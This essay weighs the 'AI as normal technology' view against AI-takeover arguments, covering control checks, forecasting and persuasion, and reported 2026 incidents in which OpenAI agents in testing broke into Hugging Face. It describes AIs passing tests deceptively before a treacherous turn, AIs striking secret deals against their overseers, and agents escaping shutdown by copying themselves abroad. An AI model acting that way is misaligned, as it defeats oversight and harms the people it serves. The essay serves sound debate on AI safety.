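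OpenAI has gone beyond the basic precautions in Cotra's scenario by stopping its training and inviting outside reviewers. But if developers mainly punish the misbehaviour they catch, Cotra would expect visible incidents to become rarer while the danger remains. OpenAI's October announcement was mostly about containment and monitoring, which limit what an AI can do without necessarily teaching it to wait until it can misbehave undetected.

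Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, would have expected incidents like these to have ordinary causes and ordinary remedies. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues similarly. He dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Societies usually deal with a dangerous industry through patches, lawsuits and investigations, and in 2026 these began within months. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with this view. Its proponents expect buyers to demand proven reliability before they adopt a system, but the agents in that attack were still being tested and did their damage before any buyer had to decide whether to adopt them.

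## The normal-technology view: capability is not yet power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that people can keep advanced AI under control with much the same tools they have used on other powerful technologies. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies because both transformed society over decades and gave institutions time to adapt.

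### Two steps to a loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor break the path to disaster into two steps. First, rising capability gives AI systems power, which they define as the ability to change their environment. Then that power leads to a loss of control. Suppose a program predicts share prices better than any human trader. If it has no brokerage account, it can't buy shares, and if its account has a limit of £10,000, it can hardly move the market. Its skill becomes power only when someone gives it more money or it finds another way to get some.

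According to Narayanan and Kapoor, those who fear superintelligence have little hope of stopping capable AI systems from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which is meant to make even a very powerful system act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can control how much power AI systems get. They support work on alignment but wouldn't rely on it as the main defence.

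Narayanan and Kapoor also say that much of the foundational literature on superintelligence uses the word "intelligence" imprecisely. They object to the popular picture that ranks animals, humans and future AIs on a single scale, because nobody can measure intelligence across species like this and it's the wrong thing to measure anyway. Humans have changed very little biologically since prehistoric times, but better knowledge and tools have made them powerful enough to alter the climate.

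The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. The reply cites a half-serious 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and several colleagues, which uses the normal-technology view's style of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. But a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person, even if it's hard to say whether a long, thin snake is.

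This answers the complaint about measurement well. It doesn't settle who would have the power, though, since a pilot controls a jumbo jet despite being much smaller.

### How they expect the checks to work

Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence comes from how slowly organisations hand important decisions to AI. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Complex models are harder to test, and their mistakes can be serious. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

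Narayanan and Kapoor think that even in less dangerous work, adoption is slower than it looks. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

This delay gives people time to notice a misaligned system before they trust it with much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never get control of a factory, let alone the world's resources. In their view, organisations normally let a system make consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable with less important ones.

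Trials like this are good at finding common faults. If a system completes 10,000 tasks without a serious error, you can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on similar tasks is below about 0.03 per cent. That still allows up to about 300 serious errors in the next million tasks, and the calculation doesn't apply to an AI planning a treacherous turn. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception of this kind "a mere engineering problem", although an important one. They expect better AI to help people detect deception, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals. But they admit that how much this helps depends on the system's design and on how much people invest in learning to read its internals. Their answer to this hardest case is rather short, given that Bostrom and Cotra explain at length why a misaligned AI would pass its tests.

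#### Cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of markets rewarding safety is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company eventually had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety contributed to both failures. Tesla was also aggressive and faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but the two leave open how much that would hurt the company.

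In this example, law and markets worked together, since Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence. But the example involves only four companies, in an industry where crashes are easy to see and investigators can usually tell whose car was responsible.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves supply the counterexample, which is social media. Competition from TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds. Market forces did too little to protect users, and regulators were slow to act, partly because researchers still disagree about which social problems the algorithms caused. If a misaligned AI gained influence gradually, by giving useful advice and steering its owner's decisions, its harms would be more like those of a social media feed, which are hard to identify, than like a car crash.

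#### Rules and other defences

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think markets are enough without law. They list American industries where companies once competed by neglecting safety, including clothing factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining, and argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the cost of that neglect. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules included circuit breakers that halt trading. These cases show that law can catch up with a dangerous technology. In several of them, though, it did so only after many people had died, and regulating after the first disaster would be too late if that disaster were irreversible.

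Even a system that had passed its trials would face other obstacles. Companies' financial controls and regulated industries' safety rules can apply whether a person or an AI proposes an action. If a bank requires two people to approve any payment above £1 million, an AI trying to make one has to deceive or persuade both of them. Security engineers also follow the principle of *least privilege*, giving each person or program only the access it needs.

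Narayanan and Kapoor want defences placed close to the possible target, because defences there work against criminals as well as AIs. An email filter can block a fraudulent message without knowing who wrote it. AI can also strengthen such defences. For example, Google has used language models to find flaws in open-source software so that programmers can fix them before attackers exploit them.

"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. The AI Futures Project objects that the military is central to arms races, and that armed forces now depend on AI from civilian companies, so military competition could discourage governments from regulating those companies. The omission is serious in an argument about power, because an army at war might give an AI access to weapons without the long trial a hospital would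 insist on. Carlsmith, however, expects bureaucracy to slow armies down as well.

### Opponents who have AI too

Two earlier critics argued that the risk literature compares AI with the wrong opponents. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task, instead of a single agent with its own goals. He argued that the rest of the world could already have comparably capable services by the time anyone built a superintelligent agent. A well-prepared world could use them to defend itself, so even a misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily be able to take over.

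Drexler also thought people could prevent AI systems from conspiring by using several systems with different designs and training, restricting what each one knows, and having some check the others' work for faults. In Yudkowsky's example of two AIs, where one wants staples and the other paperclips, both have lasting goals, so each could gain from a secret deal to split the universe. A checker that cares only about its current task and remembers nothing afterwards would gain nothing from such a deal. But companies have since built agents that remember earlier work and pursue long projects, because these are more useful to customers. The market may be removing the conditions that Drexler's safeguard needs.

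Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) similarly argues that an AI agent's ability to overpower people should be judged against people who have the best tools available. For example, an AI agent that made pictures by itself would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 with an AI image generator.

Suppose an AI could find 100 security flaws in a bank's network, and the bank's staff could find only 10 by themselves. If a tool helped the staff find and fix 90 of the 100, the AI would be left with 10. The bank would be much safer, but one remaining flaw might be enough to let the AI in.

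Grace also argued that the usual case for AI risk would imply that corporations will disempower humanity, which few people expect. Corporations can do far more than any individual, and they often pursue goals that most people don't share. The comparison is a good reason not to conclude too quickly that an AI more capable than us would control us. But corporations need human employees, who can refuse to take part, and an AI might eventually need none.

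All these arguments assume that defenders can trust their AI tools. The AI Futures Project says that if the attackers' and the defenders' AIs are both misaligned, "there is no defense", though it allows in a footnote to its reply that defence might still be possible if only some AIs are misaligned. In the worst ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China try to use their AIs against each other, and the AIs strike a deal. The claim that AIs would do this needs the same support as Yudkowsky's claim that twenty superintelligences would cooperate, and the scenario illustrates it but gives no evidence for it.

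### Whether the charge fits the four authors

Narayanan and Kapoor called much of the AI risk literature imprecise about intelligence, and described its writers as pessimistic about keeping power away from capable systems. They didn't go as far as saying that the literature moves from capability to power without an argument, and they didn't test either of their claims against particular texts. Their notes cite Bostrom and a 2023 article by Yudkowsky, but nothing by Carlsmith or Cotra, although they thank Cotra for comments on a draft. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil also review the unstated assumptions behind ideas of existential risk from AI.

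The stronger charge is partly fair when applied to Bostrom. He compares humans with beetles and worms, the kind of comparison Narayanan and Kapoor reject, and he describes his "superpowers" as skills that already include winning. But he does define intelligence, and he discusses rivals and governments at length. Anyone who rejects his conclusion needs to answer his argument that a fast takeoff would turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

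The charge of relying on a vague idea of intelligence fits Yudkowsky best, since his argument from superior capability doesn't show how capable an AI would have to be to win. It doesn't apply to his other argument, that AIs would make agreements with one another, because that argument depends on what they could verify about each other.

This criticism hardly applies to Carlsmith, because he treats people's failure to stop the AIs as a separate premise. A supporter of the normal-technology view could accept his framework and give that premise a lower probability than his 40 per cent.

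Narayanan and Kapoor would probably refuse to put a number on the risk of an AI takeover, because they think such numbers have no sound basis. A car insurer can calculate risks from past accidents, and a poker player can work them out from the rules, but neither method is available for an AI takeover. This is a better criticism of Carlsmith than the one about intelligence, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The AI Futures Project compares the situation to early 2020, when some people dismissed a Covid pandemic as too speculative to prepare for.

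Cotra states her assumption that companies race ahead until their AI could defeat everyone, so it is wrong to charge her with an oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt the assumption, such as the commercial cost of an unreliable product. But their example of a robot that steals paperclips doesn't answer the rest of her argument, because Alex, the AI in her story, knows what people want and behaves well until it can take over.

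### What the critics take for granted

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on assumptions too, above all that there will be no fast takeoff. They expect the role of AI in AI research to grow gradually. They think that even if AI methods improved very quickly, the improvements would affect society only as people built products and adopted them. Because they reject a fast takeoff, they say they don't need to look beyond the world they describe, in which AI is much more advanced than in 2025 but not superintelligent.

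The AI Futures Project agrees that progress will be continuous but not that it will be slow, since continuous change can still be fast. It also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor chose unusually cautious adopters as their examples. A hospital may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

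Those figures show that people can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, but not that people let AI make decisions. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still writes the prescription. The objection is stronger for AI companies, which the AI Futures Project counts among the most important adopters, along with governments and armed forces. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without convincing a customer or, in most cases, a regulator.

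How soon this could produce a takeoff is uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 on evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. This is evidence that people still had an essential role, though we can't infer from two cases how long that will last.

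The other large assumption is that AI won't become much more capable than people who work with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there is any useful sense of "intelligence" in which it could. This risks settling the question by definition, as Bostrom's definition of superpowers does. If everything an AI can do counts as something people can do with its help, AI can never be more capable than people using it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess, where machines far outperform humans, a person can hardly do better than accept the machine's move, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like this.

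Their own distinction between capability and power exposes a problem with this assumption. A finance director might always follow an AI's recommendations because she can no longer tell which are good. She still signs every payment, and together they may be as capable as any AI in the world, but the AI has most of the power. Human control means little unless she can recognise bad advice or limit the damage from following it.

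The AI Futures Project thinks limits of this kind will work while AIs are close to human level, and that this could gain valuable time. It expects them to fail against much more capable AIs, and illustrates this with the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will protect you from an ordinary criminal, but Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, will find another way to get your data. Besides securing their computers, intelligence agencies therefore try to make sure that their own employees aren't spies, which the AI Futures Project compares to alignment.

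#### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues). It defines "strong AGI" roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people do, just as well but faster and cheaper. The two groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it will no longer be one if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

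Three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can build it by scaling up language models, because it would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their argument therefore depends on a takeoff slow enough for institutions to keep up, much as Bostrom's depends on one fast enough to leave rivals behind.

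Lifland and colleagues also agree that alignment remains unsolved, that tests often fail to detect misalignment, and that people shouldn't let current AIs control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. If tests often miss misalignment, an organisation can follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice, see a system perform reliably for years, and still be wrong to trust it. Restricting what the system can access is then more important, because a restriction can work even if everyone has misjudged the system.

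Other critics object to the word "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens says Narayanan and Kapoor are too quick to infer that AI is like earlier technologies because its effects arrive gradually. That objection seems logically right. Electricity also spread gradually, but it doesn't make plans, so we can't learn from its history how institutions would cope with a technology that does.

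### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think humans are already close to the limit in both, because chance accounts for many of the remaining failures. Both predictions bear on how much power AI could get through skill alone.

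The Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy, illustrates such a limit. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose 70 per cent of a large group of events will happen and nobody can tell which. A forecaster who gives each event a 70 per cent chance will average 0.21, and no amount of intelligence can improve on that. A forecaster who gives each event a 60 per cent chance will do only slightly worse, averaging 0.22.

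But the limit depends on what the forecaster can find out. If a better analyst could tell that two thirds of the events were 95 per cent likely and the rest only 20 per cent likely, the average score would fall to 0.085. The AI Futures Project makes essentially this objection. It agrees that there must be a limit, but sees no reason to expect it at the level humans have reached, especially since human forecasters have improved so much since the 1980s.

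The Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, gives some evidence about this prediction. In the summer of 2025 a system from the British company Mantic finished eighth, ahead of the great majority of the human entrants. But the contest is an imperfect test of the prediction. It includes questions that aren't about geopolitics, and it rewards answering every question and updating often, which is easier for a machine that doesn't get bored. Most importantly, it ranks entrants individually, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools. Even winning the Cup wouldn't prove them wrong, because an AI would have to beat such a team by a clear margin over many questions.

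The evidence on persuasion is harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI with people who were clearly trained in persuasion. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, though, and many people are glad to give to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised this objection in 2025, about an earlier experiment in which participants could give up a £20 bonus, so they didn't come up with it in response to the new result. The new result doesn't refute their prediction, but it counts against their reason for it, which was that trained humans are already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve.

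An AI seeking power might not need people to make large sacrifices. It could ask a technician to skip one security check, or a landlord not to look closely at a tenant's documents. These favours might require very little sacrifice, so the donation experiment could be more relevant to them than it seems.

Quantity could matter as much as skill. Suppose one person in 10,000 would agree to help with something illegal. A human recruiter who approached 20 people a day would need an average of 500 days to find one accomplice. An equally persuasive AI that held a million conversations would find about 100. But 999,900 people would have refused, and any of them could report it. An AI that was better at choosing whom to ask would be much harder to catch.

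### After the incidents of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 began in testing and training, so several of the checks described in the 2025 essay had not yet taken effect.

| Check | When it can start to work | Could it have helped in July? |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in less important work | When an organisation considers using a system | No, the agents were still in testing |
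| Customers and insurers refuse an unsafe product | When the product is for sale | No, except by making the developer worry about future sales |
| Least privilege | During development | Yes, if OpenAI had restricted the agents' access more tightly |
| Security at the target | Whenever an attack happens | Yes, but Hugging Face's defences didn't keep the agents out |
| Liability | After the harm, though the threat of it works earlier | Only by making OpenAI more careful |

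In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the risks of AI come primarily from deployment rather than development. The incidents are evidence against this. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent with a route to the internet already counts as deployed, but then slow adoption by hospitals and banks offers much less protection.

Narayanan still expects the effects of AI to take decades. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview by Mounk, he says that many things have to go right before AI can do something useful in the economy. This is a good reason to expect slow growth, but a weaker reason to expect slow harm. A company may have to retrain its staff and reorganise its work to benefit from an AI agent, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't depend on any such changes.

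In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They agree with computer security experts that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, and think known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they don't think decades-old security practice will be enough as agents become more capable. They want more research on control, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that people use them.

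They say in the essay that new evidence has changed their views on AI safety, and their emphasis, at least, has clearly changed. In 2025 they wrote that keeping control of AI wouldn't require technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. In 2026 they call the control of AI agents an unsolved problem and are "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace, given the right investment and policies. They also give more attention to the companies that develop AI. They want these companies to be liable for what their agents do, and think standards for how the companies govern themselves should be one of the main ways to slow them down. If known methods would have prevented the July attack and OpenAI didn't use them, market pressure wasn't enough to make it use them.

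Liability works best when there is someone to sue. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (2026), Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that shutting down a rogue agent would also require tracing the harm to it, finding the hardware it was running on and whoever was responsible for it, and having some way to force a shutdown. In July the agents belonged to a well-known American company with its own reasons to stop them. If an agent had copied itself to rented computers in several countries, a court might find nobody to hold liable. The target's own security would still be an obstacle to the agent, but the rules for companies would have come too late.
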